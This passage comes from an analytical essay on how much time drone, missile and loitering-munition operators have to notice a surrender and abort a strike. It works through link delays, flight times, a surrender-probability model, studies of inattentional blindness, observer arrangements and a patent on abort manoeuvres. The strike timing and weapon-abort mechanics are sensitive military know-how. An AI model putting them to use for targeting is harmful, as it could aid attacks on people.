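Reported flight times for missiles fired from large drones range from 14 to about 30 seconds. *MQ-1 airstrike stops car bomb*, a US Air Force account by Clausen, reports 25 seconds from release to impact. Peter Lee, who spent two years with British Reaper squadrons, wrote in The Conversation that Hellfire missiles typically take around 30 seconds, depending on launch height and distance. Brandon Bryant, a former American sensor operator, gave 14 to 16 seconds in interviews summarised in Geographical Imaginations' *i am a camera* (2013), with an 8-second window in which he could use the laser to divert the missile. Der Spiegel's profile of him, quoted in Government Executive's *The guilty conscience of a drone pilot who killed a child* (2012), describes a 16-second flight in which he could still have diverted the missile with 7 seconds left. Bryant's accounts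 put the last abort point roughly 7 seconds before impact, but they rest on his memory alone.

The satellite link adds delay in both directions. Thirtyacre, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, gives 0.25 to 1.0 seconds each way, citing a 2005 Dutch study. Other accounts give longer delays. Paul Rolfe, a former British drone operator, spoke of a two-second delay in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *It's very odd* (2014), which could be Thirtyacre's upper figure counted both ways. Lee wrote that a control signal alone takes up to two seconds to reach a Reaper on another continent. Der Spiegel's profile put the delay in the picture at two to five seconds.

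That last range would change how we understand Bryant's best-known story. With three seconds left on the count, he saw a child walk round the corner of the house he was about to hit. If the picture was live, the child arrived too late for anyone to act. But if the count ran to the real impact and the picture was five seconds old, the child had come round the corner eight seconds before impact. Without the video delay, Bryant could then just about have moved the laser in time.

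Newer links are faster. In December 2022, the Reaper's manufacturer and the Air National Guard flew one using low-orbit satellites, and early testing indicated a significant cut in delay, according to SatNews' *GA-ASI flight tests LEO SATCOM on MQ-9A* (2023). The older delay figures are therefore probably too high for aircraft with this equipment.

An FPV pilot is much closer to the drone and has hardly any signal delay. ArduPilot's *High Definition Live Video FPV Systems* lists one commercial digital system at under 28 or under 40 milliseconds, depending on the picture quality. *Embodied Flight with a Drone* (2017) measured 48 milliseconds for a simple FPV camera and goggles, and 56.5 milliseconds for a command and the drone's reply to make the round trip over the fastest of several radios. These figures are for civilian equipment on a clear channel, and jamming would make the link worse.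 Optical fibre avoids the jamming. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* credits these drones with low delay and clearer live pictures, and the clearer picture may matter more than the low delay for spotting raised hands.

Flight times for FPV drones are partly guesswork. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module that lets an onboard computer fly the last 500 metres (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding*, 2025). With a newer version, the operator can designate a target from up to 1,000 metres away, including a vehicle moving at 80 km/h, and the drone finishes the strike by itself (DroneXL, 2026). At an assumed 100 km/h, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds and 1,000 metres in 36. The gap is far longer if a commander approves the strike before take-off, since fibre-optic drones can fly more than 20 km and stay up for around 20 minutes,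 according to Forces News.

The gap varies most for loitering munitions. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300 Block 20 Precision Loitering Munition* (2024) lists an endurance of more than 20 minutes and the ability to wave off an attack and commit again. At its sprint speed the Switchblade covers about 450 metres in 10 seconds, so a 10-second dive is realistic. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* gives an endurance of up to six hours for the Harop and 2.5 hours for the Harpy, though Bode and Watts report nine hours for the Harpy. Brookings compares these with the HARM, an American anti-radar missile, which has about 4.5 minutes between launch and detonation.

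The table marks each input as published (p) or assumed (a). The 1.5 seconds for noticing and deciding is an assumption throughout.

| Case | Gap | Last abort point to impact | Video + deciding + command | Usable time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition, 10-second dive | 10 s (a) | 4 s (a) | 0.25 (a) + 1.5 (a) + 0.25 (a) | 4 s |
| The same, with a later abort point | 10 s (a) | 2 s (a) | 0.25 (a) + 1.5 (a) + 0.25 (a) | 6 s |
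| Loitering munition, approval 20 minutes before impact | 1,200 s (p) | 4 s (a) | 0.25 (a) + 1.5 (a) + 0.25 (a) | 1,194 s |
| Missile from a satellite-controlled drone, short flight | 16 s (p) | 7 s (p) | 1.0 (p) + 1.5 (a) + 1.0 (p) | 5.5 s |
| The same, typical flight | 30 s (p) | 7 s (a) | 1.0 (p) + 1.5 (a) + 1.0 (p) | 19.5 s |
| FPV drone, last 500 m, pilot steering | 18 s (distance p, speed a) | 1 s (a) | 0.05 (p) + 1.5 (a) + 0.06 (p) | 15.4 s |
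| FPV drone, computer steers the last 1,000 m and takes no commands | 36 s (distance p, speed a) | 36 s (a) | 0.05 (p) + 1.5 (a) + 0.06 (p) | None |
| HARM missile | 270 s (p) | 270 s (a) | Irrelevant | None |

The missile rows count only flight time. Any wait between approval and release is also fully usable, because the crew can still hold fire. The 7 seconds in the short-flight row is Bryant's figure, and applying it to a 30-second flight is a guess.

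The two FPV rows differ in whether the operator can still cancel the strike after the drone locks on. DroneXL reports that the drone carries on even after it loses all communication with the operator. This is useful because jamming is worst in the last stretch. But if the drone can't receive a cancel command after lock, the last chance to abort is the moment of lock, and none of the 36 seconds of flight can be used to spare a person who surrenders. If the link survives and the software accepts a cancel, nearly all of that time becomes usable again. The time lost at the end barely depends on how long the gap is, so a commander who wants more usable time should first ask about the abort command.

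The formula adds the delays together, which may understate their combined effect. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency*, Thirtyacre had 29 fighter pilots fly 348 simulated dogfights with different delays between their controls and the aircraft, and scored their position on a scale from −1 to 1. A delay of 1.25 seconds lowered their scores by about 0.4 points in the high-speed fights, and he concluded that link delay compounds the effect of slow human decisions. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found that people driving a robot remotely became slower and less accurate once the delay passed 200 to 300 milliseconds. Both experiments involved continuous steering, so delay should affect an operator who only has to press a wave-off button less than one who must drag a laser spot onto an empty field.

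A unit can measure its own video delay instead of relying on the advertised figure. Bachhuber and Steinbach (2015), in *A System for High Precision Glass-to-Glass Delay Measurements in Video Communication*, built a rig that measures the time from camera lens to screen to within half a millisecond. For a planner deducting whole seconds, it would be precise enough to point the drone's camera at a running stopwatch and photograph the stopwatch and the operator's screen together.

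### How often a surrender would fall in the gap

Suppose, purely for illustration, that people under attack surrender at a constant rate of one per 100 minutes. Cut the gap, of length *T*, into many short slices. With *n* slices and a rate λ, the chance of a surrender in any one slice is about λ*T*/*n*, and the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − λ*T*/*n*) multiplied by itself *n* times. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λ*T*). The chance that a surrender does fall in the gap is therefore

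**P = 1 − e^(−λT)**

With λ at 0.01 per minute, the chance of surrender during the gap is 0.5% for a 30-second gap, 18% for 20 minutes, and 33% for 40 minutes, which is Sparrow's estimate for the longest run of a heavyweight torpedo.

The chance of killing someone who has surrendered depends on how much of the gap is usable, so it can be lower than the 33% chance of surrender. A torpedo that takes no commands can't be called off, so the two chances are equal. If the operator could call off a 40-minute weapon until its last 6 seconds, the chance of a surrender that came too late would be about 0.07%, or one strike in 1,500. Someone would have to watch the target closely for the whole 40 minutes, which is demanding. For the 30-second missile in the table, 10.5 seconds are unusable, and the chance of a surrender in those seconds is about 0.17%.

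These figures are for one person. With ten people in a trench, the chance that at least one surrenders during a 30-second gap rises to about 5% if each decides independently. But comrades tend to give up together, and if all ten always surrendered together or not at all, the chance would stay at 0.5%. The real figure is presumably in between.

### Why the rate is not constant

A constant rate can't be right, because it means that a soldier is as likely to surrender before he knows of the weapon as while it is diving at him. It also means that the rate never falls, however many people have already surrendered.

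The second error matters for long gaps. As Sparrow noted of ships, those who surrender are eventually taken into custody. Those most ready to surrender also tend to do so early, which leaves the more determined. Both effects make the formula's estimate too high for a weapon that searches a wide area for hours. The 33% estimate needs much less correction for custody when a torpedo is already running at a particular ship, because the crew is unlikely to be taken prisoner within 40 minutes.

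The first error could make the formula's result far too low for some short gaps. Suppose that in the 36-second FPV run the pilot instead steers all the way and can abort until one second before impact. The soldier doesn't notice the drone for 26 seconds, then hears it and becomes twenty times as likely to surrender in each of the last 10 seconds. Multiplying each rate by the time it applies, then adding the results before taking the exponential, gives a 3.7% chance of a surrender in the gap, against 0.6% at the constant rate. Most of the increase is in the final seconds, when the pilot can do least. The chance of a surrender that comes too late rises from about 0.04% to 0.8%.

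This complicates the inference that surrender in the gap is most likely with slow, audible weapons and that these are also the easiest to call off. The first part is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Russian soldiers have surrendered to drones in Ukraine, which shows that a visible drone can prompt surrender, but not how often it does. In many of those cases, the drone may also have been hovering before anyone approved a strike on the person.

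Other accounts of people who hear a weapon coming describe evasion rather than surrender. A 2012 press report in Hot Air's *Wait, you guys practice tracking enemies by using civilian cars?* says that al-Qaeda operatives in Yemen told a journalist they moved around as much as possible when they heard an American drone. In a strike that Bryant described, three men were walking when the one at the back heard the missile's sonic boom and ran towards the other two. The missile hit all three. Bryant's account suggests that a fast missile gives people too little warning to surrender deliberately.

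Some slow weapons are easy to call off. The AeroVironment page *Switchblade 300 Block 20* says the original Switchblade's 10 to 15 minutes of loitering give a team time to abort if the situation changes. But a weapon is easy to call off when it has a data link and a crew who are watching, and a slow weapon may have neither. Torpedoes are slow, but many take no commands after launch. The Harpy is also slow, and nobody needs to be watching its target. A laser-guided missile is fast, yet its crew can steer it away for part of its flight.

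A planner can still use the inference as a caution. If the target is likely to hear the weapon, it is safer to expect a burst of surrenders late in the approach and to choose a weapon that can be aborted late in its flight.

### Shortening the gap or renewing the decision

Releasing the weapon closer to the target shortens its flight, but how much this helps depends heavily on whether the operator can steer the weapon after release. For a missile that takes no commands, every second cut from the flight helps. Halving the HARM's 4.5-minute flight would halve the chance of a surrender during it, from about 4.4% to 2.2% at the illustrative rate. The gain is smaller for a laser-guided missile, because cutting its flight from 30 seconds to 16 removes 14 usable seconds and none of the 10.5 lost ones. More surrenders would, however, come before release, when the pilot only has to hold fire, which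 is simpler and more reliable than diverting a missile in flight. Lee notes that a Reaper fires from up to a few kilometres away and has to point itself at the target. Moving closer exposes it more, because it is nearer to air defences and easier to hear.

Planners can also limit how long a weapon may fly. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) recommends limits on time and area for autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, along with ways to deactivate them and for people to supervise and intervene. A time limit works just as well for an approved strike. Solving the probability formula for time gives the limit, *T* = −ln(1 − *P*)/λ. If a commander accepts a 1% chance (*P*) of a surrender in flight, and the surrender rate (λ) is one per 100 minutes, the limit is about one minute.

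A one-minute limit is severe, because at the Switchblade's loitering speed it allows only 1.7 km of flight for a munition that can travel 30 km. A limit that strict makes sense only for weapons that nobody can call off, and a commander with a reliable wave-off can allow much more time. A limit can also waste munitions, because one that reaches it without attacking is lost unless it can land for reuse, as Brookings says some can. A crew running out of time may also be tempted to attack on poor information, so the limit needs a rule that letting the munition go is acceptable.

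An approval can have its own time limit, after which the operator must ask again even if the munition still has fuel. The approval could also lapse when the operator loses sight of the person, as the Norwegian manual's rule on identifying a person again would suggest. American practice already includes something similar. In *Cleared hot*, a US Air Force article, Thompson writes that when the controller calls an abort before release, the crew hold the weapon, reset and wait for a new clearance.

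How much renewal delays a strike depends on who has to give it. Thompson reports that it takes anywhere from a few minutes to several hours to go from identifying a target to striking it, and that the ground commander usually seeks approval from the first one-star general above him. If every renewal went back to the general, many targets would be gone before the answer came. It would be more workable for the general to approve the strike and its conditions once, and for the commander on the spot to renew the approval by confirming that the conditions still hold.

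A second confirmation at commit does the most for someone who surrenders while a munition is circling. In the table, the munition approved 20 minutes before impact has almost 20 minutes of usable time, but only if somebody is watching throughout. If the commander must look again and confirm just before the dive, any earlier surrender has another chance to be noticed, and the final decision is made 10 seconds before impact. In Kabul, someone who hadn't been following the car might have noticed the child, although the inspector general called the visual evidence fleeting.

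Clausen's car-bomb case gives an idea of how much time a crew can spare for confirmation. An armoured vehicle was driving towards some 800 to 850 friendly troops. The crew coordinated and decided to fire in under two minutes. The missile flew for 25 seconds and hit about a minute before the vehicle would have reached the troops. The crew would have had time for a ten-second check before release, but not to repeat the whole two-minute process.

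The larger drawback of requiring confirmation at commit is that the enemy can stop attacks just by jamming the link, because the munition has to hold off if the commander can't confirm. Brookings observes that requiring a human to approve each target similarly undermines loitering munitions where they are most useful, in places where communications are down. An army unwilling to accept this will be tempted to let the earlier approval stand, and the gap then returns to 20 minutes with nobody able to intervene.

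## Keeping someone watching after the strike is approved

Usable time helps only if someone is watching the target. In the earlier example of a strike approved 20 minutes before impact, the operator could act on a surrender at almost any moment, but he won't learn of one while he is looking at another screen. Whether he watches the target depends largely on how much work the weapon leaves him after the approval.

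### What the operator does until impact

A crew has the most to do when the missile is laser-guided. On a Reaper, the sensor operator holds the laser spot while the pilot sees the same video, so two people have the target on their screens for the missile's whole flight. But the sensor operator is concentrating on keeping the crosshair on a man who may be walking, so the pilot is freer to notice what the man is doing with his hands.

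An FPV pilot also has to keep watching the video feed, because he steers by it. For much of the flight he sees trees, wires and landmarks, and the person may be only a few dark pixels until the last seconds. If the drone can lock on and fly the final stretch by itself, the pilot's work ends once it locks on, and he can move on to the next drone.

A loitering munition that flies its own dive needs no input from the operator after he commits it to the strike. He is well placed to notice a surrender and call off the attack, since he has a live picture, a wave-off command and nothing else to do. But the munition will also hit if he looks away, so only his orders and habits keep him watching. After launching a fire-and-forget missile, the operator normally turns to the next target. If he kept watching, he couldn't stop that missile, but he could see a surrender and avoid firing a second one at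 the same people.

Controllers of the American Tomahawk cruise missile see less than any of these operators. The fleet received a version with in-flight communications in 2004, according to *Tomahawk Fleet Experimentation, Systems Engineering, and Delivering Capability to the Fleet* (Druce, Grebe and Brewer, 2018). Because controllers can redirect this version in flight, people have to monitor it, as *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions* (Jones and Guerlain, 2004) points out. In a test described in Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting*, the missile took a photograph, sent it to a fleet headquarters by satellite and circled to await instructions. A still photograph shows a surrender only if someone has his hands up when the missile takes it.

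### One operator, several weapons

When software takes over the flying, the operator could spend the time saved watching the target, but armies are more inclined to give him extra drones. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* describes how Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, assigns up to five heavy bomber drones to one pilot. The targets can be 35 to 60 km away, more than 25 minutes' flight each way, and the pilot connects to each drone for only a few minutes to line up its strike. Ukraine does this because it is short of people.

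In January 2026, a single operator at a Florida range authorised three drones to hit three separate targets at the same time, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. Software from the manufacturer, Auterion, handled navigation and terminal guidance. The company's founder called the one-pilot-per-drone model "obsolete". However, RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* notes that nobody has yet used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

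With the Ukrainian bombers, the pilot comes back for the last part of the attack and looks at the target before he drops anything, whereas with the Florida drones, the operator's part ended with the authorisation. This matters for surrender because the bomber pilot may still see someone giving up after the strike is approved. LB.ua's *Міноборони* (2026) describes a design similar to the bombers', which Ukraine's defence ministry is expanding. The operator sees every drone on one screen, switches between them with a click and can take manual control for the final stage. The unit in that account uses it for supply runs, but an attack version could work in the same way.

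With Swarmer, another Ukrainian system, the operator marks a search area and orders the drones to attack once they have located a target. The drones then choose the exact moment to drop their bombs, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025). The swarm keeps radio silence to avoid jamming, so the operator can transmit to it only once a minute. If a man climbed out of a trench with his hands up just after a transmission, an operator who saw him at once would still have to wait about a minute to send an abort, longer than a Hellfire's entire flight.

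RUSI notes that a 2007 study predicted one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, whereas one person can control 100 today. But controlling a drone demands much less of a person than watching its target. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on interfaces for drone fleets, describes fan-out, a measure researchers use to estimate how many drones one person can handle. In its simplest form, fan-out is the time a drone keeps working on an instruction divided by the time it takes to give one. A bomber that flies for 50 minutes and needs its pilot for five of them has a fan-out of ten. A munition that needs 10 seconds of instruction and has a 20-minute gap between approval and impact has a fan-out of 120. If someone has to watch the target for the whole 20 minutes, the fan-out is one.

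The US Navy tested the limits of this kind of supervision in a simulator, where 42 of its personnel redirected highly autonomous missiles in flight towards urgent new targets. They managed 8, 12 or 16 missiles while doing secondary tasks of varying difficulty. At 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Performance dropped off once people were busy about 70% of the time. Air traffic controllers' performance declines similarly as they go from 10 or 11 aircraft to 17.

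The number of missiles doesn't carry over to strikes on people, because the participants were matching missiles to targets and didn't have to watch anyone. The 70% threshold may carry over better. That is 42 minutes in an hour, enough to watch two targets through 20-minute gaps, one after the other, with two minutes left for other tasks.

A sudden increase in the number of drones also seems to make them harder to monitor. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 people with seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 drones. In every clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to name its colour. Small changes in swarm size from one clip to the next had little effect on accuracy. When the swarm grew by eight drones, viewers were less accurate than when its size had stayed the same, and some said they felt panicked. The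 clips are about as long as a munition's dive, and a commander who approves several strikes at once creates the same kind of jump. However, the viewers were looking at the drones and knew that one would disappear, so their task was easier than noticing an unexpected gesture on the ground.

Simultaneous dives leave almost no time to notice a surrender. In the 10-second dive from the previous section, a surrender had to be visible in the first 4 seconds. Suppose one operator supervises three such dives and looks at each screen for 2 seconds in turn. Each screen then goes unwatched for 4 seconds at a time. Even if a soldier raises his hands at the very start of the dive, the operator may have just looked away, and the wave-off will then arrive at the last abort point at best. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*,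 studied such waits in general and looked for ways to shorten them with software.

Staggering the dives would give each one 10 seconds of undivided attention. It would also add 20 seconds to the attack and reduce surprise, because people at the second and third targets may hear the first explosion. The explosion might persuade some of them to surrender, which is another reason to have someone watching them.

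### What people miss on the right screen

An operator can look straight at a surrender and not notice it because their attention is on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, studied it in a setting fairly close to a strike. They had 87 civilians and 84 infantry personnel who regularly monitored security cameras watch footage of an alley and describe anything suspicious aloud, as if to a colleague on the scene.

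While four people in the footage quarrelled, appeared to deal drugs and stole a bicycle, a woman was visible in the background for 9 seconds. In one version she left a suspicious parcel, and in the other she was dressed as a pirate with a parrot on her shoulder. Of all the participants, 66% missed her. Of those who saw the parcel version, 55% missed her, even though a guard should report a suspicious parcel. The soldiers' experience did not help them notice her.

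Yet when the researchers told 20 other people to look for the woman, all of them found her. With so few people, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, but the difference between the groups is large. It suggests that "watch the target" is a poor instruction, and that the operator should be told to look for specific signs of surrender, such as raised hands, a dropped weapon or a white cloth.

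Other experiments show that people also miss serious events away from screens. In *You do not talk about Fight Club* (Chabris, Weinberger and colleagues, 2011), people ran after a man and counted how often he touched his head while others staged a fight beside the route. At night 65% of the runners missed the fight, and by day 44% did. The experiment followed a case in which a Boston police officer, chasing a suspect, ran past a brutal assault and then faced a perjury charge for saying he hadn't seen it. In a simulated traffic stop at an Illinois police academy, 58% of 100 trainees and 33% of 75 experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, so experience may have helped but didn't eliminate the problem.

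People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. Näsholm and colleagues cite a simulated luggage search in which people missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only one in a hundred did. At the previous section's illustrative rate, a person would surrender during a 30-second missile flight only once in 200 strikes. Even an operator who knows exactly what to look for would almost never see a surrender, so he may stop expecting one.

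When the gap between approval and impact is long, strikes could kill far more people whose surrender was missed than people who surrendered too late. At the same illustrative rate, a given person has an 18% chance of surrendering during a 20-minute gap, but only about a 0.1% chance of doing so in the final 6 seconds, when nobody could spare him. If the operator missed 55% of the earlier surrenders, about 10% of such strikes would kill someone who had surrendered in time. That is surely too high, since people who surrender usually keep their hands up for more than 9 seconds, which gives the operator many chances to see them. But even if the operator missed only 1%, more people would die after missed surrenders than after late ones. For a 30-second missile flight and a 55% miss rate, the two risks are about equal, at a little under 0.2% each.

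More recent work suggests that people who report noticing nothing may still have seen something. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested about 25,000 people online. In their first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared off to one side. About 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When asked whether the line had been on the left or the right, 64% of these people answered correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In later experiments, participants also tended to answer "no" when they were unsure whether they had noticed anything.

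Spotting a flashed line is very different from spotting a surrender from a diving drone, and the effect is clearer in groups than in individuals. Still, it gives some reason to ask an operator a specific question just before the last abort point. "Are his hands up?" may draw an answer from someone who would have replied "no" to "Anything unusual?" The tendency to report nothing when unsure is also worrying, because an operator who half sees a surrender may keep quiet to avoid spoiling a strike. A commander can counter this by treating a mistaken wave-off as a normal event.

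### How quickly people can stop

The operator still has to act after noticing the surrender. Police1's *Can cops really avoid 'extra' shots?* describes experiments that the Force Science Institute ran with 102 experienced police officers in Arizona. The officers pulled the trigger of a training pistol repeatedly while a green light was on and had to stop as soon as the light went out. On average, they fired once more and began another trigger pull. The slowest fired six more times.

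In a simpler test, the officers took an average of 0.25 seconds to begin firing when a light came on, and 0.56 seconds when they first had to check that all the lights in a cluster were lit. *Reasonableness and Reaction Time* (Blair, Pollock and colleagues, 2011) used a more realistic setting, in which 24 officers, most of them SWAT-trained, aimed at armed role-players who either surrendered or tried to shoot. The officers fired an average of 0.39 seconds after the role-player's hand began to move. One role-player in five had instructions to surrender, but the researchers included those encounters only to stop the officers from firing at every movement. They didn't analyse them, so they didn't report how often an officer shot someone who was giving up.

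These times suggest that the 1.5 seconds assumed in the usable-time formula for noticing and deciding is reasonable for an operator who expects a surrender and has the abort control at hand. It leaves about a second to make sense of the picture. An operator thinking about something else would take longer.

The finding about extra shots applies less well to strikes. A police officer who is firing has to interrupt a repeated movement. The operator of a diving munition has already finished his action, so a wave-off is a new one, closer to the test with a single light. FPV pilots and sensor operators have a more awkward task, because they have to reverse a continuous effort to keep the weapon on the target.

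The difficulty of stopping an action already under way matters most at commit. *Shooting Dynamics* (Jason, 2010) compares firing a gun to clicking a mouse just after noticing that the window has closed. If the soldier's hands go up as the operator presses the commit button, the operator will probably finish pressing it. A munition that accepts a wave-off immediately after commit would let the operator undo the mistake.

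### A second pair of eyes

Having the shooter alone keep watch is the fastest arrangement, because the person who sees the surrender also has the abort control. But he is busy hitting the target, so he is more likely to miss the surrender.

A second observer can have the sole job of looking for signs of surrender. The job has to be that narrow because people miss things when they have a whole scene to describe. Participants in the alley experiment were in effect observers reporting to a colleague, and more than half missed the parcel for this reason. If two such people missed it independently, both would miss it about 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55). Two people watching the same video are likely to share expectations and blind spots, so both would probably miss it more often than that. An observer with a short list of signs should do much better than a second person who is simply watching.

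The observer also needs the authority to abort the strike. If he can only suggest an abort, the shooter has to weigh the suggestion while the munition dives, and a junior observer may hesitate to speak. It is better for the shooter to break off whenever the observer calls for it and discuss it afterwards, or for the observer to have his own abort control.

A separate drone can watch from above while another attacks. Its view stays wide and steady as the attacking drone's view narrows, and continues if the attacking drone loses its video. This may also take fewer people than a full extra crew. Euromaidan Press reports that Sine Engineering, a Ukrainian company, makes modules that let a small Mavic drone fly to an observation point, work for 30 to 40 minutes and return, while the pilot only turns the camera. However, the operator may be somewhere else and have to radio the shooter.

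The table applies an assumed delay for each arrangement to three usable times from the previous section.

| How the abort reaches the weapon | Added delay (assumed) | 10-second dive | 30-second missile | FPV drone, last 500 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooter, or an observer with his own abort control | 0 s | 4 s | 19.5 s | 15.4 s |
| Observer beside the shooter calls out | 1 s | 3 s | 18.5 s | 14.4 s |
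| Crew of a separate drone makes one radio call | 5 s | None | 14.5 s | 10.4 s |
| Message passes through three people in turn | 15 s | None | 4.5 s | 0.4 s |

An army that assigns five bombers to each pilot would struggle to find an observer for every strike. Observers add the most when the weapon can be aborted late in its flight and surrender is likely, for example after an army has broadcast surrender appeals to a surrounded unit. An observer can't help the target of a fire-and-forget missile after launch, so with those weapons he is useful only before release.

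The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has launched a prize contest for software that lets people command fleets of autonomous vehicles in plain language. Users would state the effects they want, along with constraints, timing and priorities. A commander could easily state the constraint "break off if anyone surrenders", but the software would then have to recognise a surrender itself or show a person the right image in time to stop the strike.

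### Telling the other crews

Suppose three FPV crews are attacking the same trench and one pilot sees its occupants come out with their hands up. He can steer his own drone away, but the other two pilots may be looking at a different stretch of the trench or still flying towards it. If his warning has to go through his commander and then theirs, the delay will be similar to the one in the last row of the table, and their drones will probably arrive before the warning reaches them.

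If all the crews can hear the same channel, a single call about the surrender reaches them all. The call has to identify the place and the people in terms every crew understands, so the crews need to agree on names for the trench and its parts before the attack. Each crew then breaks off before asking any questions. A crew that has released a weapon it can no longer control should report this, so that the commander knows something will still land there. The commander can also suspend every approval for that trench that hasn't yet led to a release or a commit.

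The 2021 Kabul strike shows what can happen when information takes a slower route. It didn't involve a surrender, but it killed civilians who had not been recognised as such. *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, a CNN report by Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand, cites three sources who said the CIA urgently warned, just after the launch, that civilians were likely in the area, possibly including children inside the car. The missile hit seconds later.

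The military sometimes asks intelligence agencies to watch a particular car. The agencies share what they see in real time, but the ground force commander decides whether to fire. CNN couldn't establish whether the military had told the agencies it was about to fire. Mick Mulroy, a former CIA officer and Pentagon official with no first-hand knowledge of the strike, said that if the agency had no way to know, "there's something really wrong there".

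A faster route for the warning might still have been too slow. In the table's 30-second missile flight, the crew cannot abort for a surrender in the last 10.5 seconds even if they see it themselves, and each person who relays a warning lengthens that period. The public record is also limited. According to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023), the newspaper had to sue to get 66 redacted pages of an uncompleted military investigation.

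SOFREP's *The CIA Warned the Military* reports that as many as six Reapers followed the car for eight hours. According to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021), the official review by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, found a series of errors but no criminal negligence. One error was failing to notice the child on the video. The watchers were looking for signs of a bomb and mistook the water jugs that the driver loaded into the car for explosives. That focus may help explain why they missed the child.

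When a commander approves a strike, he can avoid part of this problem by telling everyone watching the target, including people in other organisations. If the CIA's analysts had already suspected that children were in the car, hearing of the approval would have given them a reason to speak up before the launch.

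## Calling off or diverting a weapon in flight

After seeing a surrender and deciding to stop the strike, the operator still has to divert the weapon. How late the operator can do this depends on the weapon's speed, its turning ability and whether it has the power to climb. Some loitering munitions can break off a dive and go back to circling. The operator can only steer a laser-guided missile to a different point of impact, and can't divert a fire-and-forget missile at all.

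### Why a closing weapon is harder to turn away

A falling weapon can reach only part of the ground below it, and that part shrinks as it falls. Miralles (2015) calls this region a "maneuver cone" in *Multimode Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, a US patent (number 9,127,908) owned by AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade. A guided bomb lands short of its target if it dives as steeply as it can, and beyond it if it glides as far as it can. Everything it can still hit lies between these limits, which move towards the target as the bomb gets closer.

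The distance a missile can be diverted shrinks quickly as impact approaches. If a missile can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, about the acceleration of gravity, it can move ½ × 10 × *t*² metres off its line in *t* seconds. With 10 seconds left it can land 500 metres away, with 5 seconds 125 metres, with 2 seconds 20 metres and with 1 second only 5 metres. Halving the time left cuts the distance to a quarter and the area within reach to a sixteenth. The acceleration is only an illustration, and a real missile also takes a moment to respond.

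A guided bomb or missile can choose where it comes down within the cone, but it has to come down. The patent's remedy is a small drone with enough energy and turning ability to leave the cone altogether:

1. The drone circles until the operator commits it to a target, and it stores the position from which it began the dive.
2. During the dive it homes on the target by itself and keeps checking for a command to stop.
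3. When the command arrives, it pulls up, generating more lift than its own weight, and runs its motor to climb. Without the motor, drag would have cost it too much energy to regain its height.
4. It returns to the stored position or to its earlier circuit, where the operator can see the target and attack again.

Miralles expects that a drone of one to two kilograms can repeat this during a flight of 10 to 30 minutes, although each climb drains the battery and shortens its remaining range.

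Even this drone reaches a point of no return in the last two to three seconds before impact, when the cone closes and the drone will hit either the target or the ground nearby. Some versions need the command to arrive at least two seconds before the closest approach. Miralles adds 0.5 to 1.5 seconds for a human operator, in line with the 1.5 seconds assumed in the usable-time formula, and suggests that an input three seconds out may be early enough.

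Those two to three seconds are easy to check. At the last possible abort point, according to the patent, the drone can manoeuvre at about 2.0 to 2.5 times the acceleration of gravity. If that figure is its total lift, supporting its weight takes up 1.0, which leaves 1.0 to 1.5 to bend its path upwards. A drone at speed *v* with upward acceleration *a* follows a circle of radius *v*²/*a*. Coming out of a dive at angle θ to the ground, it loses (*v*²/*a*)(1 − cos θ) of height. Dividing by sin θ gives the distance along the dive path, and dividing by *v* gives the time. The drone must therefore start to pull up at least this long before impact:

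**t = (v/a) × tan(θ/2)**

At the Switchblade's sprint speed of 45 metres a second, a 60-degree dive needs 1.8 to 2.7 seconds, close to the patent's range. A 45-degree dive needs 1.3 to 1.9 seconds. These times do not include the drone's response time.

A slower or shallower dive lets the operator abort later. AeroVironment lists three selectable attack angles for the Switchblade 300 Block 20, so a planner who expects surrenders should ask for the last point at which the strike can be aborted at each angle. In a shallow dive, however, trees or a trench wall can hide the person for longer.

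A later version of the patent, reproduced in RPX's *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle*, claims a drone that keeps an escape path open while it homes. Another claim covers a drone that dives with its motor off and restarts it to break away. Miralles notes that cutting power in the dive makes the drone quieter. A soldier who can't hear the drone has less reason to look up and raise his hands, so the quiet dive may prevent surrenders that could have been honoured by breaking off the attack. Patent claims define what a company wants to protect, so none of this is evidence of how a fielded weapon performs.

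Miralles also suggests diving at a target just to look at it. While a small drone circles, its camera may show a building clearly but not distinguish one person from another. The operator can start a dive, study the closer picture and break off before impact. This would be a good way to check a man's hands before anyone approves a strike on him. But it relies entirely on the abort working, and the man can't tell the dive from an attack. He may surrender, run or shoot, and the operator has to remember that the dive provoked his reaction.

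### What the Switchblade's makers and users report

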